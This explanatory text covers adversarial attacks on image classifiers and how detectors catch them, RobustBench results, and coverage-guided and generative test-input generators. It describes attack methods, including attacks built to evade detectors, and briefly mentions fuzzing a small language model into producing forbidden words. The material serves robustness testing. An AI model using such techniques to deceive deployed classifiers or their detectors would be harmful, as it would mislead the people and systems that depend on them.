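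A neural network's decision boundary is curved, so DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current image, takes the shortest step to the approximate boundary, and repeats until the prediction changes. With more than two classes, it steps toward the nearest boundary. DeepFool doesn't guarantee the smallest possible change, but its changes are much smaller than FGSM's. On the ImageNet classifier GoogLeNet, DeepFool's changes averaged 0.19% of the image's ℓ₂ length, compared with 4.7% for FGSM with ε just large enough to make the network misclassify 90% of images.

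### What the detector sees

The table applies the simplest detector score, 1 minus the largest softmax value, to the two-feature example.

| Attack | Altered input | Prediction and confidence | Uncertainty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | A, 0.88 | 0.12 |
| DeepFool | (0.18, 0.41) | B, 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Sign step of 0.7 | (0.3, 0.7) | B, 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Iterated, stopped when the prediction changes | (0.25, 0.75) | B, 0.56 | 0.44 |
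| Sign step of 1.5, or all ten iterated steps | (−0.5, 1.5) | B, 0.92 | 0.08 |

A detector with a threshold of 0.3 rejects the three weak attacks and accepts the strong one. No threshold can reject the strong attack without also rejecting the clean input, because the strong attack has a lower uncertainty score. Researchers usually summarise a detector's performance as its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial input gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen nominal one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. If every nominal input resembled (1, 0), the same classifier and detector would have an AUROC of 1 for a sign step of 0.7 and 0 for a step of 1.5.

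Tuna and colleagues measured this effect on MNIST with a detector that scored inputs by entropy, which is highest when the softmax values are spread evenly over the classes. Their iterated attacks completed all their steps.

| Attack | AUROC at ε = 0.12 | AUROC at ε = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Basic iterative method | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| PGD | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| DeepFool | 0.90 | 0.87 |

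Uncertainty peaked near the point where the prediction changed and then fell as the attack pushed the image further into the wrong class. DeepFool stops at the decision boundary, so a larger limit made little difference to it.

On CIFAR-10 the trend reversed, and the AUROC for the basic iterative method rose from 0.84 to 0.95 as ε increased from 0.02 to 0.04. The smaller limit may have been too tight for the attack to fool the network reliably. The rise may also reflect how Tuna and colleagues used the scores. They trained a logistic regression on scores from labelled clean and adversarial images, and it could learn to flag unusually low entropy, which a detector that rejects only high uncertainty cannot do.

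A detector that examines the pixels can have the opposite weakness. Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, trained a simple classifier to recognise attacked images from their Fourier spectrum, which records how much coarse and fine pattern an image contains. On CIFAR-10 it caught every image from AutoAttack, a strong combination of attacks, at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. It missed 53% of those from DeepFool, which is no better than guessing. Whether a pixel-based or a softmax-based detector ranks higher therefore depends on the attack, because strong attacks leave more traces in the pixels and weak ones leave the softmax values less certain.

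### Foolbox and other libraries

Few researchers write these attacks from scratch. Lorenz and colleagues took five from Foolbox, a Python library, and named CleverHans and AdverTorch as alternatives. *Auto-ART* (2026) also lists IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. A shared library makes an experiment easier to repeat, but the tester still has to choose the distance limit and may leave the number of steps and the stopping rule at the library's defaults. Tuna and colleagues, for instance, ran Foolbox's attacks with default settings. Reproducing an AUROC requires all of these settings and the library's version.

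### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein released AutoAttack in 2020 so that different groups could test their networks in the same way without tuning an attack by hand. It runs four attacks in turn:

- a version of PGD that uses the ordinary training loss;
- a version of PGD that uses a ratio of differences between logits, which stays the same if a network multiplies all its logits by a constant;
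- FAB, which looks for a small change that crosses the decision boundary;
- Square Attack, which uses only the network's outputs and no gradients.

AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, and each receives only the images on which the previous ones failed. Robust accuracy is the percentage of test images that the network still classifies correctly after all four. According to *Auto-ART*, Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 defended networks and found that published robust accuracy was often more than 10 points too high. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) still describes AutoAttack as the standard tool.

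*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard around AutoAttack. Its best-known list covers CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, which allows each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, to change by at most 8. The table gives selected entries from RobustBench as of April 2026.

| Network | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) | Lowest accuracy found by any test (%) |
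|---|---|---|---|
| First place: large network trained with 300 million synthetic images (2024) | 93.68 | 73.71 | 73.71 |
| Second place: MeanSparse (2024) | 93.60 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| Stable Neural ODE (2021) | 93.73 | 71.28 | 64.20 |
| PGD-based training (2018) | 87.14 | 44.04 | 44.04 |
| k-Winners-Take-All (2020) | 79.28 | 18.50 | 7.40 |
| No defence | 94.78 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Every defended network in the table was trained on adversarial images or builds on a network that was. k-Winners-Take-All also changes the network's activation function. The leaderboard ranks networks by the last column, so MeanSparse is second despite its higher AutoAttack score. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the RobustBench leader scores 75.22% on ordinary images and 42.67% under AutoAttack.

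The CIFAR-10 list contains no network published after 2024, so it may not include the best current methods. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found the same gap in July. It also found that the 98 networks on the list averaged 87.5% accuracy on ordinary images and 53.4% under attack. On ordinary images, they were on average 7.6 points less accurate than undefended networks of the same or a similar design.

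A robust accuracy measured by an attack is an upper bound, since a better search might find more errors. For one network on the list, there is a mathematical proof that at least 32.24% of its predictions are correct and cannot be changed within the perturbation limit. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so the attack missed errors on at most 0.4% of the images. Such proofs are rare, and this network classifies only 44.73% of ordinary images correctly.

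Robust accuracy doesn't measure detection. The leading network is wrong on about 26% of attacked images, and its score would be the same whether a detector could catch all of those errors or none. RobustBench generally excludes defences that make random choices or run an optimisation for each prediction, because they often make gradients harder to use without making the network much more robust.

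Lorenz and colleagues argue that perturbations of 8/255 are unrealistically strong, because their simple detector could almost always spot the altered images. The detector was more reliable at higher resolution, missing 11% of AutoAttack's images on a 32-pixel version of ImageNet and 4% on a 64-pixel version. Their argument is a fair objection to using a RobustBench score to predict the security of a complete system that includes a detector, but it doesn't undermine the score as a measure of the classifier alone. Their attacks weren't designed to evade the detector, so the detection rates may be too high.

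### Attacks made for another network

Weiss and colleagues compared detectors on adversarial images but left out ensembles, which combine the predictions of several networks. Their attacks had targeted a single network, and an ensemble does not depend on that network.

Suppose that we add a second classifier to the two-feature example, and that it computes z = 2x₁ − 0.5x₂. It agrees with the first on the clean input, with the same confidence of 0.88. The first classifier misclassifies the weak attack's input, (0.3, 0.7), but the second still predicts A. An ensemble that averages their probabilities also predicts A, with a confidence of 0.52. A tester who labels this input "adversarial, should be rejected" would penalise the ensemble's detector for accepting a correct answer. Both classifiers misclassify the strong attack's input, (−0.5, 1.5), and the ensemble predicts B with a confidence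 of 0.89.

An adversarial input transfers when it is made for one network but also fools another. Goodfellow and colleagues found that transfer was common between similar networks. They trained twelve networks on MNIST that differed only in their random seeds. The ensemble misclassified 91.1% of digits when FGSM targeted all twelve networks, and 87.9% when it targeted only one. However, they used a large step (ε = 0.25). A minimal attack such as DeepFool only just crosses the target network's decision boundary, so small differences between networks can more easily prevent transfer.

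Adversarial inputs transferred less well between networks that were trained differently. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one network partly on adversarial digits and another in the ordinary way, then tested both on adversarial digits made for each. The ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of the digits made to fool it, but only 40.9% of those made to fool the other. The adversarially trained network misclassified 17.9% of the digits made to fool it and 19.6% of those made to fool the ordinary network.

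Adversarial images made for one network can occasionally expose errors in another that a direct attack misses. In the RobustBench table, the Stable Neural ODE entry's robust accuracy falls from 71.28% to 64.20% when testers add images made for the network on which it is based. A direct attack can fail on a vulnerable network because the defence makes the network's gradients misleading.

Researchers usually call an adversarial image strong if the network it targets is very confident in the wrong class, but this confidence does not reliably predict whether the image will also fool other networks. *How the Softmax Output is Misleading* (2018) questions this use of softmax values and shows three altered images of an arctic fox that a ResNet-50 classifies with the same confidence, although its raw outputs for them are very different.

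The choice of network also affects how well confidence works as a detector. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a radial basis function network, which gives a class a high probability only when the input is close to a stored pattern. The network misclassified 55.4% of the adversarial digits, but its average confidence in those errors was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. A confidence threshold would have caught most of the errors. However, such networks cope poorly with ordinary variation in the input, so they are not a practical replacement.

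No set of adversarial images is neutral for comparing detectors on different networks. Reusing one network's images favours the others, while attacking each network separately gives each detector a different test. Separate attacks are usually better, provided that the tester uses the same limits and stopping rule throughout and reports how often each attack succeeded.

### Testing against attacks that know about the detector

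Most of the detection results above come from attacks designed only to fool the classifier, but an attacker who knows about the detector has reason to evade it too. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner examined ten published detectors and found that, when the attacks took the detector into account, the detectors were weaker than their original evaluations suggested.

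One of the ten detectors, which was based on uncertainty, caught 96% of MNIST images from two early attacks while wrongly flagging fewer than 1% of clean images. It caught only 75% of images from a stronger attack that ignored the detector, and it was less effective still when the attack took the detector into account. Testing with only the early attacks would therefore have overstated how well it protects against stronger ones.

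A detector-aware test can miss a defence's weaknesses. Tramèr and colleagues reported in 2020 that many published defences were weaker than claimed, even though their inventors had tried to test them this way. An inventor may not search hard enough for flaws in their own defence. RobustBench therefore invites outsiders to submit tests tailored to particular defences, and such tests account for the low final scores of MeanSparse and k-Winners-Take-All.

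The same caution applies to detectors that do well on strong attacks. Alongside entropy, Tuna and colleagues tested a score based on how closely an image's representation inside the network resembles those of the predicted class. On the basic iterative method, its AUROC rose from 0.77 to 0.98 as ε increased, while entropy's fell. All their features combined reached 0.99 at the higher limit. But they had trained the score on images from this same attack, and none of their attacks was designed to evade it. Weiss and colleagues expect detectors of unfamiliar patterns to be much harder to attack than softmax detectors. They did not test this, and Carlini and Wagner's results are a good reason to do so before relying on it.

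### Worst cases and ordinary conditions

Where a corruption benchmark takes an average, an adversarial test counts an image as correct only if the network gets every permitted variation right:

P( f(x + δ) = y for every δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for all i )

Here δ is the change to the image, and δᵢ is the change to its i-th pixel value. An image counts as a failure if even one δ makes the network misclassify it, even when an enormous number of others are harmless. This is why the undefended network in the RobustBench table can score 94.78% on ordinary images and 0% under attack.

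Random noise is very unlikely to produce that δ. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digits with added random noise of the same size as their attack, and it still misclassified 86.2% of the adversarial digits, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise. They describe adversarial inputs as unlikely to occur naturally, but somebody can still feed them to a real system. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, many altered images still fooled an ImageNet classifier after being photographed with a phone camera.

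Adversarial inputs are therefore suitable for testing a detector that must withstand deliberate deception, such as one that protects an identity document checker. They are a poor way to estimate how many errors a detector will catch in fog or with a worn camera lens. An operator who faces both risks needs both kinds of test, and averaging the two scores would hide a failure on either.

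## How do test generators search for inputs that make a network fail?

A gradient attack makes one small change to one image, but software testers usually want a varied set of failures and some measure of how much of the network's behaviour they have tried. Most of the generators they have built since 2017 repeat one cycle: alter a seed, run the network on the result, score it, and keep the best-scoring versions for further changes. A generator can alter the pixels directly, a line drawing that a program then turns into pixels, or the list of numbers from which a generative model produces an image.

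### Neuron coverage and DeepXplore

Testers of ordinary software measure code coverage, the share of a program's instructions that their tests have run, because an instruction that no test has run may contain a bug. Code coverage is of little use for a neural network, which runs almost the same instructions on every input. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found that in most of the systems they tested, a single random input reached 100% code coverage but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons.

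They proposed neuron coverage instead. A neuron is one of the network's small computing units. It outputs a number, and it counts as activated if that number exceeds a threshold t. The neuron coverage of a set of test inputs T is the share of neurons that at least one of the inputs activates:

NCov(T) = |{n : out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T}| / |N|

Here out(n, x) is the output of neuron n for input x, and N is the set of all neurons. The formula printed in *DeepXplore* has a "for all" sign in place of "at least one", but the paper's definition in words matches the version above. If a network has eight neurons and a picture of a red car activates five of them, the coverage is 5/8. If a picture of a face activates two of the other three, the two pictures together cover 7/8.

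Researchers hope that unusual inputs will activate neurons that ordinary tests miss and so expose mistakes. Pei and colleagues imagine a network with one neuron that responds to red and another that responds to noses. The network might mistake a clown for a car, and ordinary testing would miss this because few photographs contain a red nose. Tests can reach complete neuron coverage and still miss the mistake, because a red car and an ordinary face would activate both neurons without any test combining the two features.

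DeepXplore, the generator that Pei and colleagues built around this measure, needs several networks trained for the same task and an unlabelled seed that they all assign to the same class c. It picks one network j at random and changes the image to increase this sum:

Σ_{i≠j} Fᵢ(x)[c] − λ₁ · Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂ · fₙ(x)

Fᵢ(x)[c] is network i's softmax value for class c, fₙ(x) is the output of a neuron that no test has yet activated, and λ₁ and λ₂ balance the terms. The first two terms push network j away from class c while the other networks keep predicting it. The last term pushes the neuron toward activation.

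For example, three networks might each give "car" a value of 0.9 for the seed, while the inactive neuron outputs 0.1. With λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0.5, the sum is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95. After several changes to the image, two networks might still give "car" 0.8 while network j gives it 0.3, and the neuron's output might have risen to 0.6. The sum is then 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.6. At each step, DeepXplore changes the image along the gradient of the sum, and saves it as soon as the networks disagree about the class.

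DeepXplore restricts the gradient to keep the changes plausible. It can brighten or darken the whole image, alter one small rectangle, or add several tiny black patches that imitate dirt on a lens. To keep an Android app working, it only adds entries to the app's manifest, a file that lists such things as the permissions the app requests.

Pei and colleagues tested 15 networks on five datasets of photographs, digits, driving scenes, PDF files and Android apps. On average, DeepXplore found one disagreement per second on a laptop. In one case, a steering network correctly turned left on a bend but turned right, into the guardrail, when the image was slightly darker. DeepXplore's inputs also reached 34.4% higher neuron coverage than the same number of random test inputs, and 33.2% higher than adversarial ones. This shows that the coverage term increases coverage, but not that higher coverage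 exposes more faults.

### Fuzzing loops: DLFuzz, TensorFuzz and DeepHunter

DeepXplore needs several similar networks, which is a practical obstacle. *DLFuzz* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) removes this requirement by comparing a single network's predictions for an original image and an altered copy, which should match if the change is too small to see.

DLFuzz's search is based on fuzzing, an older technique for testing ordinary software. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of randomly altered inputs and records any crashes. A coverage-guided fuzzer also keeps each altered input that causes new code to run and alters it again, so successive changes can reach program states that a single random change would almost never reach.

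DLFuzz changes an image by following a gradient rather than at random. The gradient increases the values of the four classes ranked just below the predicted one, lowers the value of the predicted class, and raises the outputs of ten chosen neurons. After each change, DLFuzz adds the image to a list of seeds for further changes if neuron coverage has grown enough and the image's relative distance from the original is below 0.02. The required growth falls over time because new coverage becomes harder to find.

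Guo and colleagues ran DLFuzz on six of DeepXplore's networks with 20 images each. It generated between 135% and 585% more adversarial images than DeepXplore, with changes 80% to 97% smaller. The researchers inspected all 366 images and found that each still showed its original class. Neuron coverage was only 1.1% to 5.6% higher. DLFuzz can also change any pixel slightly, while DeepXplore is limited to changes that imitate lighting or dirt, so the additional failures may have little to do with coverage.

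*TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) replaced neuron coverage with a measure of novelty. It adds random noise to an image and records the network's activations, often only the logits. If no stored set of activations lies within a distance L of the new ones, the image counts as new coverage and TensorFuzz adds it to the collection. For example, if L = 1 and the only stored logits are (2, 1, 0), TensorFuzz discards an image with logits of (2.3, 0.9, 0.1), which is 0.33 away, and keeps one with logits of (0.5, 2.4, 0.2), which is 2.06 away.

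TensorFuzz searches without gradients, so it can look for faults even when nearby inputs show no sign of them. One such fault is NaN ("not a number"), the result of an invalid calculation such as zero divided by zero. Odena and Goodfellow deliberately trained a digit classifier with a formula that could produce NaNs but never did on the MNIST data. In each of ten runs, TensorFuzz found an input that produced a NaN, while ten random searches of 100,000 samples each found none.

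TensorFuzz also compared a classifier that calculates with 32-bit numbers to a version that uses 16-bit numbers to save memory. The two versions agreed on all 10,000 MNIST test images, but for 70% of the images it started from, TensorFuzz found a nearby input on which they disagreed. Random search with the same number of changes again found none.

*DeepHunter* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2018) changes images in eight ways that a camera might. Four alter pixel values (contrast, brightness, blur and noise) and four move the pixels (shifting, scaling, shearing and rotation). A long chain of such changes can ruin an image, so DeepHunter allows only one change that moves pixels per image. It also requires every change to a pixel's value to be smaller than β × 255, unless fewer than a share α of the pixels have changed.

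Suppose α = 0.05 and β = 0.2. Up to 39 of an MNIST digit's 784 pixels could then change by any amount, but if more changed, each would have to change by less than 51 on the 0-to-255 scale. DeepHunter measures these changes against the image after any movement, because even a small shift alters many pixels without changing what the image shows. The rule is only a rough safeguard for the label, since changing 39 well-placed pixels could close the top of a 4 and make it look like a 9.

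DeepHunter mutates images in batches and keeps a batch if it increases coverage. Users can choose from six coverage criteria, including neuron coverage and two finer measures based on each neuron's output range during training. K-multisection coverage divides this range into k equal slices and counts how many the tests reach. Neuron boundary coverage counts outputs above or below the range.

### Does coverage predict fault finding?

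*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* reviews 89 papers published between October 2017 and April 2025. According to the review, coverage-guided testing assumes that exploring more of a network's behaviour makes finding errors more likely. The review lists how structural coverage relates to the aims of testing as an open problem.

The TensorFuzz experiments are good evidence that coverage can guide a search, because they included a direct comparison with random search. But they tested TensorFuzz's own measure of novelty, mainly on faults in numerical calculations. In a third experiment, on a small language model, TensorFuzz's advantage over random search depended on the fault. Both made the model repeat words, but in 24 hours TensorFuzz made it produce six of ten forbidden words and random search only one.

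Neuron coverage has a weaker record. Odena and Goodfellow cite a result by Sun and colleagues in which 25 random MNIST test images activated almost 100% of a classifier's neurons. A measure that is almost at its maximum after 25 ordinary images cannot guide a search for rare failures. A higher activation threshold or a finer criterion makes full coverage harder to reach, but the newly covered states don't necessarily contain more errors. Harel-Canada and colleagues tested this in 2020 by adding neuron coverage to the objective of existing attacks. They found that higher coverage was associated with fewer detected defects, images that looked less natural, and errors concentrated in fewer classes.

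In *FuzzInsight*, Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026) compared seven criteria and three ways of choosing seeds on four image datasets, giving 84 set-ups. Some of the criteria use only the network's latent space, its internal representation of an input near the output layer. Surprise coverage, for instance, measures how unusual an input's representation is compared with those of the training data. Latent space class dispersion relies mainly on the centre of each class in that space.

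| Criterion guiding the search | Average time to complete fuzzing |
|---|---|
| Latent space class dispersion | 128 minutes |
| Surprise coverage, based on likelihood | 148 minutes |
| Surprise coverage, based on Mahalanobis distance | 152 minutes |
| Neuron coverage | About 19 hours |
| K-multisection coverage | 2 days, 4 hours and 29 minutes |

The criteria differed much less in their results than in running time. A search guided by one of the faster criteria scored about as well on the other criteria as searches that targeted them directly. Vekariya and colleagues then retrained the networks on the failures they had found. Accuracy on other fuzzed images rose by an average of 77.5 percentage points, while accuracy on the original test sets fell by 0.4 points, and no criterion was consistently best. A tester therefore has little reason to spend two days on k-multisection coverage. But comparing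 the criteria with each other cannot show whether any of them beats unguided mutation. The accuracy gain was also measured on images altered in the same ways as the new training data, and Mu and Gilmer's work on MNIST-C showed that such gains can carry over poorly to other alterations.

The choice of seeds made a clearer difference. Vekariya and colleagues counted how many of the available seeds led to at least one failure. The share was only 7.0% with TensorFuzz's rule for choosing seeds, which favours recent additions to the collection. It was 64.6% with DeepHunter's rule and 77.6% with a new rule that spreads the changes more evenly. Reporting only the number of failures could hide this difference, since thousands of failures might be variations on a few images.

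### Changing a drawing instead of its pixels

A search that makes small pixel changes can reach only images close to its seeds, whatever coverage measure guides it. Riccio and Tonella point out that the failing inputs it finds look more like an attacker's work than like images a camera would record. Their generator, DeepJanus, changes a compact description of the input instead of its pixels.

DeepJanus converts the pixels of a handwritten digit into a vector drawing, a set of curves shaped by a few control points. It moves some of the points slightly and converts the drawing back into pixels. Moving one point can lengthen the tail of a 9 or open the loop of a 6, and the result still consists of smooth strokes, whereas changing the same number of pixels directly would produce specks.

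DeepJanus looks for pairs of very similar digits, one that the network classifies correctly and one that it misclassifies, so the decision boundary passes between them. The search favors pairs that are close to the boundary and different from those already found, so the final pairs cover many parts of the boundary. If a person can easily read the digits near the boundary, the network fails too early, whereas errors on barely legible digits are more excusable. The same method works for a self-driving system and for a network that estimates where a person is looking.

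DeepHyperion, which Zohdinasab and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses similar drawings to find which input properties are associated with failure. It arranges digits in a grid whose axes are measurable features, such as the boldness of the strokes and the slant of the digit. Each cell holds the digit that has come closest to making the network fail. When DeepHyperion alters a digit, it measures the new version's features to find the matching cell. It stores the new version there if the cell is empty or holds a digit that is further from failure.

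The finished grid shows which kinds of input make the network fail. If all the failures are in the cells for thin, strongly slanted digits, a developer knows to add more of those digits to the training data. A plain list of a thousand failures would show this less directly. Empty cells are harder to interpret, because that combination of features may be impossible or the search may not have reached it.

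Both tools require a good model of the input. Curves describe a digit well, and a few points along the centre line can describe a road, but there is no known short list of control points that can describe every photograph of a dog.

### Searching in a generative model's latent space

A generative model learns such a description from examples. It turns a latent vector, a list of numbers with no fixed meaning, into an image resembling its training data. Test generators use three kinds of generative model.

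A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of two networks trained together. The encoder compresses an image into a latent vector, and the decoder rebuilds the image from that vector. Training penalises poor reconstructions and pulls the latent vectors towards a standard normal distribution, so small changes to a vector tend to produce small changes in the image.

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, also has two networks, but they compete. The generator turns random vectors into images, and the discriminator learns to distinguish these from real ones. The images are often more realistic than a VAE's, but training is less stable, and the generator may learn to produce only a few kinds of image.

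To train a diffusion model, a program adds noise to images step by step until only noise is left, and the model learns to reverse the steps. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes the noise gradually, often following a text prompt. The results can be very realistic, but every image requires many steps.

SINVAD (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2020) searches the latent space of a VAE. It encodes a seed image, adds a random value to one number in the latent vector and decodes the result. It uses either the classifier's softmax values or surprise coverage to decide which changes to keep. Feature Perturbations, by Dunn and colleagues, instead alters the outputs of a generative model's first layers, which represent high-level features of the image. It guides the search using a distance from misclassification calculated from the softmax values.

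Latent search is useful because most small moves in latent space lead to another plausible image, while most random changes to pixels lead to noise. Researchers often justify it by saying that the latent space is much smaller than the space of pixels, but this is a weaker argument because it is not always true. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, used latent vectors of 400 numbers for a VAE and 100 for a GAN to produce MNIST digits of 784 pixels, but their diffusion model used 16,384.

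### One search, step by step

Maryam and colleagues ran the same genetic algorithm on all three kinds of model. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidates, discards the worst and combines the best. Theirs tries to minimise a score called fitness:

fitness(x) = σ_expected(x) − max_{i≠expected} σᵢ(x)

Here σ_expected(x) is the softmax value of the class that the image should belong to, and the second term is the highest value of any other class. The fitness is close to 1 when the network is confident and right, close to 0 near a decision boundary, and negative when the network predicts another class. The search runs as follows:

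1. Generate an image from the seed vector, and stop if the network already misclassifies it.
2. Make 25 variations of the vector by adding random noise multiplied by a step size δ.
3. Turn all 25 vectors into images, run the network on them and calculate their fitness.
4. If any fitness is negative, return the image with the lowest value and stop.
5. Double δ if the best fitness has not changed since the previous round. Otherwise, reset δ to its initial value.
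6. Keep the 10 vectors with the lowest fitness. Make 15 new ones by joining the first part of one to the second part of another and adding noise.
7. Return to step 3, for up to 250 rounds.

The invented trace below uses a latent vector of only three numbers, an initial δ of 0.1, and a population of four, two of which survive each round. The seed is a 5.

| Round | Best latent vector | Value for "5" | Highest other value | Fitness | δ for new vectors |
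|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | (0.5, −1.0, 0.8) | 0.90 | 0.07, for "3" | 0.83 | 0.1 |
| 1 | (0.5, −1.2, 0.8) | 0.80 | 0.15, for "3" | 0.65 | 0.1 |
| 2 | (0.6, −1.3, 0.9) | 0.62 | 0.33, for "3" | 0.29 | 0.1 |
| 3 | (0.6, −1.3, 0.9) | 0.62 | 0.33, for "3" | 0.29 | 0.2 |
| 4 | (0.8, −1.6, 0.9) | 0.45 | 0.50, for "3" | −0.05 | Search ends |

In round 1, the other survivor is (0.6, −1.0, 0.7). The algorithm combines its first number with the last two numbers of the best vector, which gives (0.6, −1.2, 0.8). It then adds noise of (0, −1, 1) multiplied by 0.1, which produces the best vector of round 2. No new vector improves on it in round 3, so the algorithm doubles δ, and the larger changes push one image across the decision boundary in round 4.

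The algorithm assumes the final image still shows a 5, but human assessors found that many of the images Maryam and colleagues generated no longer showed the expected class.

The search also stops as soon as the prediction changes, so its images tend to give softmax detectors an advantage, as weak adversarial attacks do. In the trace, the simplest detector's uncertainty score rises from 0.10 for the seed to 0.50 for the final image.

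### Four generators compared

Researchers tested most generators on different networks and with different measures when they introduced them. *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared four under the same conditions: DeepHunter, SINVAD, DeepFault and AdvGAN. DeepFault identifies neurons that are active mainly when the network makes mistakes, then alters images to activate those neurons more strongly. AdvGAN trains a GAN to produce small changes to images that cause the network to make mistakes.

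They paired MNIST with the small network LeNet-5, CIFAR-10 with VGG16, and ImageNet with EfficientNetB3. For each pair, they gave the generators ten separate sets of 100 correctly classified images. They kept the generators' default settings and averaged the results.

| Dataset | Generator | Seeds with at least one failure (%) | Generated images that failed (%) | LPIPS | Spread of change size | Seconds per image |
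|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | DeepHunter | 71.4 | 38.2 | 0.45 | 0.64 | 2.2 |
| MNIST | DeepFault | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| MNIST | AdvGAN | 99.1 | 99.1 | 0.12 | 0.52 | 15.6 |
| MNIST | SINVAD | 89.0 | 89.0 | 0.29 | 1.45 | 57.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | DeepHunter | 72.0 | 6.0 | 0.23 | 1.81 | 46.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | DeepFault | 90.0 | 90.0 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | AdvGAN | 83.8 | 83.8 | 0.29 | 0.72 | 25.2 |
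| CIFAR-10 | SINVAD | 52.3 | 80.2 | 0.56 | 4.93 | 87.0 |
| ImageNet | DeepHunter | 34.0 | 2.3 | 0.22 | 4.56 | 1,080 |
| ImageNet | DeepFault | 42.6 | 42.6 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 743 |
| ImageNet | AdvGAN | 32.0 | 32.0 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 60 |
| ImageNet | SINVAD | 100 | 100 | 0.94 | 0 | 540 |

LPIPS measures how different two images look by comparing a trained network's internal representations of them. A lower value means the generated image looks more like its seed, which Mzoughi and colleagues treat as naturalness. They measure diversity by the spread, which is the standard deviation of the size of the changes.

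SINVAD's perfect score on ImageNet is an artefact. Its VAE could not handle such detailed photographs and produced invalid images, some of them entirely black. Ranking the generators by failures alone would therefore put SINVAD first on ImageNet, even though it did not work there.

DeepHunter's success rate depends on whether the tester counts seeds or generated images. On CIFAR-10, it found a failure for 72% of the seeds, but only 6% of the images it generated caused one. That low rate is acceptable when running the network takes little compute, but it is wasteful when each image takes minutes to produce, as on ImageNet, where DeepHunter needed 18 minutes per image.

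No generator was best on all three datasets. DeepFault scored 1% on MNIST and 90% on CIFAR-10. Its average change to the MNIST digits was tiny (0.13, compared with 7.85 on CIFAR-10), so its poor result there may be due to its default settings as much as its method. Mzoughi and colleagues report a trade-off between finding faults and keeping inputs natural, but there are exceptions, such as AdvGAN, which found the most failures on MNIST and also had the lowest LPIPS there.

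The quality measures are weaker than the failure counts. LPIPS compares an image with its seed, so a natural photograph of the same dog in a different pose could score badly. The spread of change sizes doesn't reflect what the changes are, so a generator that made a thousand different alterations of equal size would have a spread of 0.

### Steering a diffusion model with gradients

SINVAD failed on ImageNet because of the limits of its VAE. A diffusion model can produce convincing photographs, but a genetic search has to generate hundreds of them to find each failure, and random noise gives it little control over what changes. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients instead of random changes. Its generator, HyNeA, is built on a hypernetwork, an auxiliary network that adjusts the inner workings of another network.

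HyNeA first has a diffusion model generate an ordinary image, for example of a goldfish, and checks that the classifier recognises it. It then copies parts of the diffusion model into the hypernetwork and connects the copy to the original through layers whose weights are all zero. At first, the copy therefore has no effect. The classifier's output feeds into the copy, and HyNeA trains it to reduce this loss:

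L = ‖X − X₀‖ + CE(ŷ, t)

X₀ is the first image, X is the current one, and ‖X − X₀‖ is the square root of the summed squared pixel differences. CE is the cross-entropy, which falls as the classifier's output ŷ moves towards a chosen wrong class t. HyNeA calculates the gradient through the classifier and back through every denoising step, but updates only the hypernetwork and its connections. Leaving the original diffusion model unchanged helps keep the images realistic. HyNeA generates the image again after each update and stops when the prediction changes. It restarts the training for every new test image.

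Weissl and colleagues compared HyNeA with two other generators, Mimicry and GIFTbench. Mimicry blends latent vectors in a GAN, and GIFTbench is the diffusion version of Maryam and colleagues' genetic search. They tested ten ImageNet classes with three classifiers. The table shows the results for one classifier, WideResNet-50.

| Generator | Predictions changed (%) | Structural similarity to the first image | Classifier runs per test image | Seconds per test image |
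|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyNeA | 100 | 0.76 | 25 | 94 |
| Mimicry | 82 | 0.21 | 2,498 | 109 |
| GIFTbench | 100 | 0.56 | 700 | 206 |

Structural similarity is 1 for identical images. HyNeA kept much more of the original picture than the other generators did, and the results for the other two classifiers were similar. HyNeA also always reached the intended wrong class, while 84% of GIFTbench's images fell outside the two classes the classifier originally ranked highest. Reaching the intended class matters only if the tester wants a particular mistake, since the fitness formula that Maryam and colleagues used accepts any wrong class.

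HyNeA needed 99% fewer classifier runs than Mimicry but took only 13% less time, because calculating gradients through a diffusion model is slow. Its running time also varied greatly from image to image. On photographs of faces, where the task was to change one predicted attribute, such as "smiling" or "eyeglasses", HyNeA took 221 seconds per image and Mimicry took 52. But HyNeA succeeded in every case, compared with 47% for GIFTbench and 1% for Mimicry. On driving scenes, HyNeA changed all the detections that Weissl and colleagues examined, and GIFTbench changed 72%.

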